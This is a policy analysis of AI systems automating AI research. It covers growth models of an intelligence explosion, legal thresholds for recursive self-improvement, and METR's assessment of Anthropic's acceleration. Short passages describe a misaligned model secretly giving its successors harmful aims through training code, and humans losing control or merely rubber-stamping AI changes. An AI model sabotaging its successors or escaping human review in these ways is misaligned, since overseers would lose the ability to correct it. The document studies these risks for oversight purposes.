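S is software quality, meaning how much useful work a developer can get from a given amount of computing. R is research effort and c is a constant. λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but λ is lower if they duplicate each other's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves.

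While people do the research, R grows only as fast as a company can hire them. If AI does all of it, R grows in proportion to S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting S in place of R, with a new constant k, gives:

growth rate of S = k × S^(λ − β)

Progress therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, continues at a steady rate if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller.

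Suppose that β is 0.5. Each time the software doubles in quality, harder ideas cut the growth rate by 29%. If λ is 0.6, the doubled workforce raises the growth rate by 52%, which more than makes up for this. The net effect is growth about 7% faster, so the next doubling takes 93% as long. If λ is 0.4, the doubled workforce adds only 32%, and the next doubling takes 107% as long. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

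| Doubling | λ = 0.6 | λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Second | 11.2 months | 12.9 months |
| Third | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Fourth | 9.7 months | 14.8 months |
| Fifth | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth | 6.4 months | 22.4 months |
| All ten together | 7.5 years | 13.9 years |

Software keeps improving in both columns. Ten doublings make it about a thousand times better, which takes seven and a half years in one column and nearly 14 in the other.

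If the pattern for λ = 0.6 continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 15 years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this. He argues that in practice, improvement comes in rounds, because a developer has to design, train and test a model before using it to build the next. If a round has a minimum length, only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period, so infinite growth within that period is impossible.

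Ord thinks it more plausible that progress would speed up as AI took over the research, settle at a much faster rate when the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off as the software approached its limits. This path could still be extremely dangerous, because the faster stage might last long enough to produce systems far beyond human ability.

### Work that AI cannot speed up

The calculation above assumes that AI does all the research. Suppose instead that it speeds up a share f of the work s times, while the rest goes at the old pace. If a project used to take one year, the unchanged part still takes (1 − f) years and the faster part takes f/s years. The overall speed-up is:

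1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI makes 80% of the work in a one-year project ten times faster, f is 0.8 and s is 10. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 years, or a little over three months, so the overall speed-up is about 3.6 times. The work that AI did not speed up takes up 71% of that time. Even if AI did its share instantly, the project could not go more than five times faster.

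Making AI faster at tasks it already does soon stops helping much. When f, the share of the work that AI speeds up, is 0.8, raising s, the speed-up on that share, from 10 to 20 increases the total speed-up only from 3.6 to 4.2. Raising f to 0.9 while s stays at 10 increases it to 5.3. How far AI speeds up progress therefore depends heavily on whether it learns to do the remaining tasks.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model-building much more than others, which could produce "growth spurts" that later stall. For example, if a developer's code already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, even a perfect programmer can only double the code's efficiency. After that, progress depends on the parts that AI cannot yet improve.

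Davidson took computing power for experiments most seriously as a bottleneck. Researchers usually have to test an idea by training a model with it, so if the number of chips stayed the same, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for the final training of models.

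Davidson thought that plentiful AI labour could overcome some of this. AI researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from small tests. OpenAI had already predicted a GPT model's performance from experiments that used about a ten-thousandth of the model's computing power. A reader of the talk's transcript objected that academic and open-source researchers far outnumber those at the leading companies but achieve much less, presumably because they have fewer chips.

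Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied whether limited computing power for experiments would prevent AI from rapidly speeding up its own progress. The answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient software would reduce the computing power needed for experiments and frontier training by the same proportion, so experiments would still be just as far below frontier scale. If small experiments remain informative, computing power is a much weaker constraint. Nobody outside the AI companies has enough data to settle the question.

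Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some frontier models. Davidson suggested that a company could trade a little quality for speed. If its researchers had found ways to make training 10,000 times more efficient, it could train for one month instead of three and still keep a 3,333-fold gain. Developers can also improve a finished model without retraining it from scratch, though it is unclear by how much.

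A shortage of data is less likely to slow AI research than research in other fields. A model can change some code, run it and measure the result within minutes, which gives it new data to learn from. In biology, it may have to wait for cells to grow. AI could therefore become superhuman at improving software while remaining mediocre at tasks whose results are slow or hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues think such narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

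### What the estimates show

Much of the early research came from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that feedback from fully automated research could overcome diminishing returns and significantly accelerate progress. In a follow-up, Davidson and Houlden modelled how large the acceleration would be. Their model depends on the returns to research, how much automation initially speeds up progress, how far software is from its limits, and how much AI researchers hinder each other.

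*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) brings much of this evidence together. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They define an intelligence explosion as AI compressing years of progress into months or less, so their argument does not require infinite growth. They consider such an explosion possible but uncertain.

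They first estimate how large an automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens of text a day. In one test, AI systems produced about 500,000 tokens while working on research problems for up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the few thousand people frontier developers employ. The calculation assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than current models, but they might cost much more.

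The figures for the strength of the feedback come from a 2025 study by Ho and Whitfill, which estimated λ divided by β from the history of three areas of AI research. Progress accelerates if this ratio is above 1. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, but the uncertainty was large, and the 90% range for two of the three areas included values below 1.

Averaged across the three areas, λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01. Chan and colleagues combine these figures with an estimate that software improvements currently double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times faster than today.

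This forecast depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. In the earlier example, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5 give a ratio of 1.2, the bottom of the range of central estimates. If software again took 4.5 months to double the first time, progress would take about five years to become ten times faster. By then the software would have to be 10 billion times better, compared with about 370 times in the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Software might well reach its limits long before improving that much, so a ratio just above 1 does not guarantee a dramatic acceleration.

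The average λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high, since it means that twice as many researchers would make more than twice as much progress. Developers may have been adding chips as well as researchers during the years studied, in which case the estimate credits researchers with gains that came from more computing. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this possible overestimate, but they also give reasons why the true figure could be higher. For example, the estimate leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training phase.

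Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already self-sustaining, meaning that AI capabilities would keep accelerating even if the company added no more people or chips. They multiply three quantities: how much extra research effort improves software, how much better software raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (a measure that combines many AI tests), and how much a higher score increases research effort. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is greater than 1.

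They put the first quantity at about 1 and the second at 6.5, but have almost no direct evidence for the third. The third would have to be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Engineers at Anthropic had reported that a recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point would raise productivity by about 9%. The researchers think the engineers' figure is very likely too high, so they conclude the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

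The gap between 9% and 15% is smaller than the uncertainty. Ho and Whitfill put the first of the three quantities, λ divided by β, between 1.2 and 1.9. Using 1.9 instead of 1 would lower the required gain to about 8% a point, slightly below the 9% estimate. One uncertain input could therefore change the conclusion, but the two studies measure research effort differently, so this does not show that a self-sustaining acceleration has begun. In a note on the work, two of the co-authors describe the calculation as "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration (METR (2026)).

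Forecasters have generally considered a large acceleration possible but unlikely. In August 2025 a panel forecast the growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the software. The median expert gave a 20% chance that this growth would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) gave 8%. The panel made these forecasts before developers handed most of their programming to AI, so its members might give higher figures now.

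### Dangers that do not require a runaway

Some of the danger does not depend on how fast research goes. A misaligned model that writes training code could secretly give its successors the same harmful aims, and people who leave most of the research to AI may lose the skills they need to notice. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note by Davidson, recommends strengthening protection against such sabotage as AI does more of the work, well before progress speeds up significantly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that full self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control. The case for having people review a model's changes to its successor therefore holds even if every optimistic estimate of λ is wrong.

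A modest speed-up would also leave regulators short of time. If a regulator needs three months to test a model and progress is 3.6 times faster, developers will make as much progress during the test as they would have made in almost 11 months at the old rate.

Forethought regards software progress at three times its 2020–2023 pace as dangerous. At that pace, a developer that used to halve the computing needed for training every year would halve it every four months. After a year it would need an eighth as much computing for the same result, which Forethought compares to the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Forethought thinks AI would probably have to automate more than 75% of research tasks to reach that pace. The bottleneck formula gives a similar answer, since making 75% of the work ten times faster makes the whole 3.1 times faster.

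Davidson guessed in 2023 that about half of recent AI progress came from software and the rest from more computing power. If so, tripling the rate of software progress would only double the rate of AI progress overall, assuming computing power kept growing at its old pace.

AI could also speed up work on safety. In computer security, an AI system might repair weaknesses as quickly as another finds them. Defence against biological attacks is harder to speed up because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and distribute a vaccine. Chan and colleagues therefore expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in some fields. A developer could reduce this problem by assigning more of its AI researchers to safety.

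Even a loop that fades can cause a dangerous burst of progress. Suppose that full automation makes software progress ten times faster at first, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5. The pace would fall by half only after ten doublings, when the software was about a thousand times better. A legislator who learns that λ is smaller than β should still ask how much automation could speed up progress at first.

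### Conclusions that need a runaway

Other warnings depend on a much larger acceleration. A company that is a few months ahead of its rivals has a modest advantage at today's pace, but if it makes ten years of progress in one year, the others may never catch up. Chan and colleagues fear that such a lead could let a company or government overpower the institutions that normally restrain it. A rival country might attack first to prevent that.

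Whether a government would have time to respond once the process begins depends on how fast research moves. If it moved at three times the normal pace, a well-prepared regulator could still test models and revise its rules. If a year's progress took five weeks, a three-month test would cover about two and a half years of progress, and only restrictions that took effect automatically would be likely to help. A strict limit on the pace of research is therefore easier to defend if runaway progress is a serious possibility, but testing and human review are worthwhile either way.

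Officials may be unable to tell which kind of acceleration they are seeing. Ord shows that growth rates of 10%, 20% and then 30% a month can occur in a process that never becomes infinite, and that no one can tell from returns over a limited period whether a process will eventually explode. Better forecasts would require figures on how developers divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no public data on spending on AI labour.

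## Writing a self-improvement threshold into law

A self-improvement threshold is a stated level of AI R&D automation (the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI), or of the resulting speed-up, at which a duty or restriction begins. To determine when AI research has become too fast, a law must use facts that an official can establish, such as a test result or the share of the work that AI does. It cannot use λ or β, because nobody can get their values directly from a company's records.

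A careless definition of recursive self-improvement would ban either ordinary work or nothing at all. Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* reports that some companies count any contribution from AI to a better model, while others count only AI that does the whole job autonomously. The broad meaning would make it illegal for an engineer to ask a chatbot to find a bug in training code, which engineers have done for years. The narrow meaning would currently apply to nobody, as far as anyone outside the companies knows. RAND's *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

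### Weak and strong recursion

Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models and now works at OpenAI, distinguishes weak from strong recursion in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron or railways carried the materials for more railways. Strong recursion is full self-improvement, in which an AI plans and builds its own successor. As far as Ball knows, this has never happened.

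Ball thinks only strong recursion justifies a prohibition. He wants people to keep practical control of AI companies, no matter how much progress that sacrifices, and he supports laws to enforce this worldwide.

He thinks weak recursion carries risks because it could make frontier models improve faster over the next year or so than they ever have, including in chemistry and code-breaking. He therefore accepts embedded evaluators, published reports of worrying incidents even when nobody was hurt, strict cybersecurity, and audits of safety practices. But he argues that a ban would also take away tools that developers need for safety. Developers already use AI to watch other agents for misconduct, strengthen their own security, and study how models work.

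Critics can reply that speed alone may be dangerous. People can make every major decision at a company and still move too fast to understand the results. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says the period when the most extreme risks emerge is "where it's most important to go slowly and cautiously".

His Forethought note gives another reason, competition between companies. While progress depends on chips, companies have to wait for new ones, and each can rule out a secret leap by a rival because it knows roughly how many chips the rival has. If software progresses rapidly, companies don't have to wait and can no longer rule out such a leap, even if people remain in charge.

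Ball's distinction is a good basis for a prohibition, since few people would defend handing a company over to its own AI. But it should not be the law's only threshold, because a developer can move from weak to strong recursion gradually. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, sorts self-improving systems by how much of the process still involves a person. A law that applied only once nobody was involved would give officials no warning that a developer was approaching that point.

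In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes legislation that includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement".

### Can a law define self-improvement?

Lorica doubts that a ban could be enforced without a clear definition. He distinguishes between AI that makes one bounded improvement and AI that improves the process for finding further improvements. A coding agent that improves a training pipeline might be doing either. He also asks whether running experiments and selecting the best results would count.

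The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US nonprofit, defines recursive self-improvement in its *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* as a process in which an AI system improves its own architecture, training process or code in ways that make it "meaningfully more capable", and the improved version then makes further improvements.

This describes the idea well, but a company's lawyers could find gaps in it. A developer that used one model to build a different one could argue that neither had improved itself. It could also dispute what "more capable" means. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain asks how anyone would know what counts as better, since developers might ask each new AI to refine that definition as well.

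IST acknowledges that experts have not agreed which signals should lead to closer monitoring or a pause. In August 2026 it announced an $875,000 grant for a project to develop rules and safeguards. It expects self-improvement to emerge gradually from better models, tools and ways of coordinating groups of agents. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, project leader Krystal Jackson asks how to tell recursive self-improvement from routine development and which configurations need stronger safeguards.

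The same model can be safe in one configuration and dangerous in another. A model that only suggests code to an engineer has little chance of building a successor unnoticed. It has a much better chance if it can change the training code, start large training runs and give work to thousands of copies of itself. To tell these cases apart, a legislator has to look at a model's tools and permissions as well as its test scores.

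Lorica's objection is strong against a law that bans "recursive self-improvement" in those words, but weaker against one that sets a measurable limit without using the phrase. A speed limit works this way. Police can measure speed without having to define dangerous driving, and legislators accept that some fast drivers are safe and some slow ones are not. Whether such a law covered Lorica's coding agent would depend on a measurement, such as how many hours of research it did or how much computing it used.

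### Wording that already exists

Frontier developers have written thresholds for their own safety policies. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that such policies may need to become compulsory standards (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*).

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has the most detailed wording. A developer meets the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. A developer also meets it if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research.

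Anthropic would find a dramatic acceleration if it observed or expected its models' overall capabilities to improve at twice the usual rate. It measures the doubling against both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing, must also plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

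The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of self-improvement capability. A model is "High" if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it lets the company produce a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024.

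Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is vaguer about speed because it sets no number. One level applies when developers have used a model to make AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The other applies when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, proposed a stricter limit at an International Dialogues on AI Safety meeting in Beijing. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The limit also covers an AI system creating new systems with similar or greater abilities.

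The words "and assistance" make the Beijing line stricter than a requirement for human approval alone. If a person approved a plan and AI then carried out all of it, the developer would have approval but no human assistance. The statement gives no way to measure how much assistance is enough.

| Source | What the AI can do | How fast progress is | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Replace its whole research staff | Twice the baseline rate | Expected and fastest past rates without significant AI help |
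| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | Work as a superhuman research scientist | Five times the earlier rate | 2024 |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Do all the work of any AI research team | "Substantially" faster | Historical rates |
| Beijing dialogue, 2024 | Copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | No limit | No baseline |

A legislator should not simply require each company to follow its own threshold, because the thresholds differ and companies can change them. If progress became three times as fast, Anthropic would exceed its threshold for speed, while OpenAI could still be below its own. Anthropic once set its ability threshold at the work of one entry-level researcher, which is far lower than replacing the whole research staff. It rewrote its policy in February 2026 and revised it four more times by July.

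### A test of ability

The simplest trigger is an examination. A clause might read:

> A developer must comply with this Part if its AI systems, alone or together, can complete at least five of the regulator's ten research tasks without human help.

Forethought suggests a test like this because it can give a warning before AI has sped up research. The test works if its tasks are easy enough that a model that fails them could not cause a sudden, large acceleration, even if the results don't predict how much faster research will become.

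A developer could evade the clause by giving its model poor tools or too little time during the test. The regulator can reduce this problem by running the test itself with the best tools available. A developer could also divide the work among specialised models that would each fail the test, which is why the clause includes the words "alone or together".

A false alarm is likely when a model is good at well-defined tasks but can't tell which questions are worth studying, because it might pass the test without speeding up the company's research. Forethought suggests giving a few employees access to such a model and running a randomised trial to see whether it makes them more productive. If the company then continues, it should review that decision every month for six months.

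### The share of research done by AI

A legislator could also look at who does the work:

> A developer must comply with this Part if AI systems do more than 80% of its AI research and engineering in any quarter, measured by the hours skilled people would have needed for the same work.

Which developers a self-improvement threshold covers depends heavily on the unit it measures. The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* notes that one developer reported AI writing over 80% of its new code in May 2026 but leading only 26% of its internal research and development tasks in August. A clause would have applied to that company if it counted lines of code, but not if it counted tasks led by AI.

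A developer could keep its official share down by naming an engineer as the leader of each project, even if the engineer did almost nothing. A false alarm could come from work that nobody would otherwise have done. If an AI system wrote 10,000 routine software checks, the developer would have to count all the hours people would have needed to write them, even though the checks might barely affect the next model.

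AI can also do a large share of a project's work without speeding the project up much. By Amdahl's law, a project goes 1.8 times as fast if AI does 90% of the work twice as fast, and 3.1 times as fast if AI does 75% of the work ten times as fast. A threshold set at 80% of the work would cover the first project but miss the second, faster one.

Officials would need much better information to use this trigger. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting of how much research the leading companies have automated. IFP, a US think tank, recommends that companies publish information on these trends and that Congress require them to disclose how they manage the risks.

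### A measured speed-up

A speed-up factor is the current rate of AI progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. It deals most directly with the argument that speed alone is dangerous:

> A developer must comply with this Part if its most capable models, released or not, improve as much in 12 months as they would in 24 months at the baseline rate, unless the developer shows that automated research was not a substantial cause.

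A law that sets its threshold at a doubling has to specify what must double. Anthropic reworded its own threshold in April 2026 because readers could take the old version to mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of its researchers. These measures can differ greatly. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate, while staff using its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive.

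Anthropic uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. If a developer uses three times as much computing in a normal year and its algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two normal years would bring an 81-fold gain, so progress at twice the rate means an 81-fold gain in one year, not 18-fold.

If AI instead doubles the rate of software progress only, computing still grows threefold, algorithms become nine times as efficient, and the combined gain for the year is 27-fold. That is one and a half times the normal rate, which is too slow for Anthropic's threshold but fast enough for Forethought's proposed early warning, which ignores computing. In this example, software would have to improve at three times its normal rate, Forethought's danger level, to produce the 81-fold gain that meets Anthropic's threshold of double the normal combined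 rate.

A developer could evade the clause by leaving its best internal models out of the figures. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. A developer could also report scores on a test its models had nearly mastered, where little improvement is possible.

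A new data centre could cause a false alarm, because a company with far more chips may improve its models quickly without help from AI. The last part of the clause deals with this, but it requires the developer to separate the effect of AI from that of chips, staff and human ideas.

### Computing spent on automated research

Instead of training compute, a self-improvement clause could count the computing that AI agents use while they do research:

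> A developer must comply with this Part if it uses more than 10^23 operations in any 30 days to run AI agents that plan, write or carry out AI research.

A model with 500 billion weights does about 10^12 operations for each token it produces, so the monthly limit of 10^23 operations would allow roughly 100 billion tokens. Chan and colleagues used 500,000 tokens per research session. At that rate, the limit would allow about 200,000 sessions of up to eight hours each, or as many working days as 10,000 people put in over a month.

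This trigger has the advantage that computers can record their own use. It also covers the computing used to run models, which training figures leave out. Ball notes that developers have greatly increased this use for programming, designing experiments and analysing results, which he considers much of AI research.

But a developer could describe its research agents' work as product testing. It could also stay under the limit by using a more efficient model, since a model with a tenth as many weights would use about a tenth of the computing for the same number of tokens. Like a training threshold, this one would become less effective as the technology improved.

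Safety work could easily set off a false alarm. A company might use thousands of agents to look for ways its next model could deceive people, and every hour they worked would count towards the limit. Legislators could exempt safety research, but Forethought warns that it might be hard to separate from other research. The exemption would also give developers a reason to classify all their work as safety research.

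### The absence of a human decision

The last trigger puts Ball's strong recursion into legal language and comes closest to the Beijing red line:

> No developer may let an AI system decide the goals, design or training data of a new model unless a named employee has reviewed and approved that decision.

A company could comply on paper while its employees approved everything they saw. An engineer who signs off 400 changes in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Thomas Cao, a professor of technology policy at Tufts University, warns in Cybernews' *AI builds its own successors* that engineers can become "rubber stamps" because they can't check AI agents' work in time.

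Cao thinks a better measure of oversight is how long engineers take to notice a problem and recognise how serious it is. An inspector could measure this by planting harmless faults in a model's proposed changes and recording how many the reviewers found, and how quickly. If a company's reviewers missed most of the faults, humans would not be in control of the model's changes even though they approved them.

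Since long before today's models, engineers have used simple programs to try thousands of training settings overnight and keep the best. No person approves each setting, so a strict reading of "design" would forbid the practice and could cause false alarms. The law could let an employee approve a range of settings in advance, as long as the program could not change the range.

### What a usable clause needs

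No single trigger suits every purpose. A rule about human decisions suits a prohibition best because it forbids what almost everyone considers unacceptable. A measured speed-up is better for deciding when weak recursion needs more supervision, and a test of ability can give notice before the speed-up begins. Figures on computing and the share of work are more useful as evidence than as triggers, since companies can meet or avoid a fixed limit without much change in how fast they progress.

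The law then needs a fixed baseline. If AI progress became 40% faster every year, comparing each year with the one before would never show a doubling, even though progress would be more than five times as fast after five years. Forethought uses 2020–2023 as its baseline, before AI did much of the research. Legislators could choose the same years and require companies to keep the same measure of progress, or to show how any new measure relates to the old one.

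The measurement period must be long enough to rule out luck. Forethought would have companies measure every two months and look for three years' worth of software progress in 18 months. But a company could confirm this only after it had made all three years' worth of progress. If AI is very likely to be the cause of the faster progress, Forethought would accept one year's worth in six months.

Anthropic avoids some of this delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors in November 2026 that it had met its threshold on this basis. Zinner objects that the public has not seen enough of the forecasts to judge them. A law that relied on forecasts would need to make companies give the regulator the figures behind them.

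The burden of proof can decide the outcome even when both sides accept the same evidence. METR's estimate of 1.9 has a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the threshold were two, the regulator probably could not prove that Anthropic had passed it, and Anthropic probably could not prove that it had not. The developer should carry the burden for duties such as testing, because it holds the data and can comply at modest cost, but a government that wants to stop research altogether should have to show more.

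An early-warning level would make that dispute less important. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds that are earlier or easier to measure, with lighter requirements. If reporting and outside review began at 1.5 times the baseline, METR's whole range would be at or above that level, and officials could start work while people still disputed whether the pace had reached twice the baseline. They would still need the test of ability, because a sudden acceleration could pass both levels before anyone had confirmed that it had reached the first.

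## Measuring whether the threshold has been crossed

A law can set its limit at twice the usual rate of progress only if someone can measure that rate. The most thorough public attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But its evidence also fits speedups well above and well below that, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

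### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR said in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it wanted to assess whole companies instead of one model at a time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how it did this at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time assessors there. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models free of charge, mainly to analyse the data.

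The assessors worked from records and conversations. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that they neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It puts models and tests on a single scale, so a model that passes harder tests gets a higher score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included three recent models that Anthropic had not released, and dated each one by the day most employees could start using it.

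Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

METR then weighed this result against the interviews and the evidence it could not publish. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Some members disagreed.

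The finding covers well-specified tasks, which have clearly right or wrong results. Nobody knows how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which research question to study. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

METR looked for anything that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of computing power for experiments, and found no significant obstacle, though it was not confident about this. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of the opening of METR's report, notes that the team changed its mind about several bottlenecks as it received more detailed information.

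### Why the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9

The confidence interval around 1.9 runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

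This assumption matters because the newest models differ from older ones mainly on the hardest tests. The harder those tests are assumed to be compared with the rest, the more points a model gains by passing them, and the faster recent progress looks. A regulator would have little to worry about at 1.1, but at 2.9 Anthropic would be making almost three years of progress in one.

The estimate also dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations, and nobody outside the companies can tell which is right. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' are.

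A lasting acceleration is also hard to distinguish from a single jump. Suppose a company's models normally gain 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 14 points at once. Scores would rise by 29 points that year, then by 15 points a year again. If the law measured only that year, regulators would conclude that the pace of progress had almost doubled.

Anthropic's Mythos models may have caused such a jump. METR thought its data on newer, unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible. dprkay replotted the scores and accepts that a jump alone does not explain them. However, dprkay found that they also fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This is one forum user's analysis, produced with help from an AI model, but anyone can repeat it from the published chart.

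Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 in the document Anthropic published with one of its Haiku models, and that adding newer, unreleased models raised it to 1.9. An official who waited for those models to reach the market would have seen the faster pace months late, if at all.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's use of compute did grow, but that growth had not sped up in a way that could explain the acceleration.

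Other causes are harder to exclude. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long. METR thought such factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. One researcher told the assessors that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that AI let people try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program.

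The 80% figure is therefore a judgment. If it is right and progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the gain is 0.9, and AI's share of that gain is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. AI alone would then have raised the rate of progress from 1 to 1.72, so a law that required AI to have caused a full doubling would not yet apply.

A legislator might instead compare the company's current pace with what its pace would be today without AI. The other causes account for the remaining 0.18 of the gain, so without AI the company would progress at 1.18 times the old rate. Its current pace is therefore 1.61 times what it would be without AI (1.9 divided by 1.18). The table shows both calculations for other speed-up factors, with AI's share fixed at 80%.

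| Speed-up factor | Where the figure comes from | Rate with AI's part of the gain only | Rate compared with no AI today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | Low end of METR's plausible range | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.4 | Models from all developers included | 1.32 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 | Main AECI estimate | 1.72 | 1.61 |
| 2.8 | Top of the confidence interval | 2.44 | 2.06 |
| 3.0 | High end of METR's plausible range | 2.60 | 2.14 |

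Progress would have to be 2.25 times as fast as before for AI's contribution alone to double the earlier rate, and 2.67 times as fast to be double what the company could achieve without AI. These calculations assume that AI gave no help before October 2025. Anthropic's engineers were already using it for programming by then, so the calculations probably understate AI's total effect a little.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

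Anthropic's policy applies its factor of two to total progress and requires only that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. An 80% share easily counts as substantial, so the figure of 1.72 does not settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the assessment alongside the policy and concluded that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz). Her conclusion is a reasonable reading of METR's overall judgment. Under the policy, it also matters whether the trend is likely to produce even greater acceleration. METR did not find a serious bottleneck, which suggests that it is.

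Anthropic could still dispute the result. An estimate of 1.9 is below two, and METR measured well-specified tasks while the policy refers to overall capabilities. The baseline might also be too low. Anthropic compares its current pace with the fastest rate it has achieved without significant help from AI, and METR warned that the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

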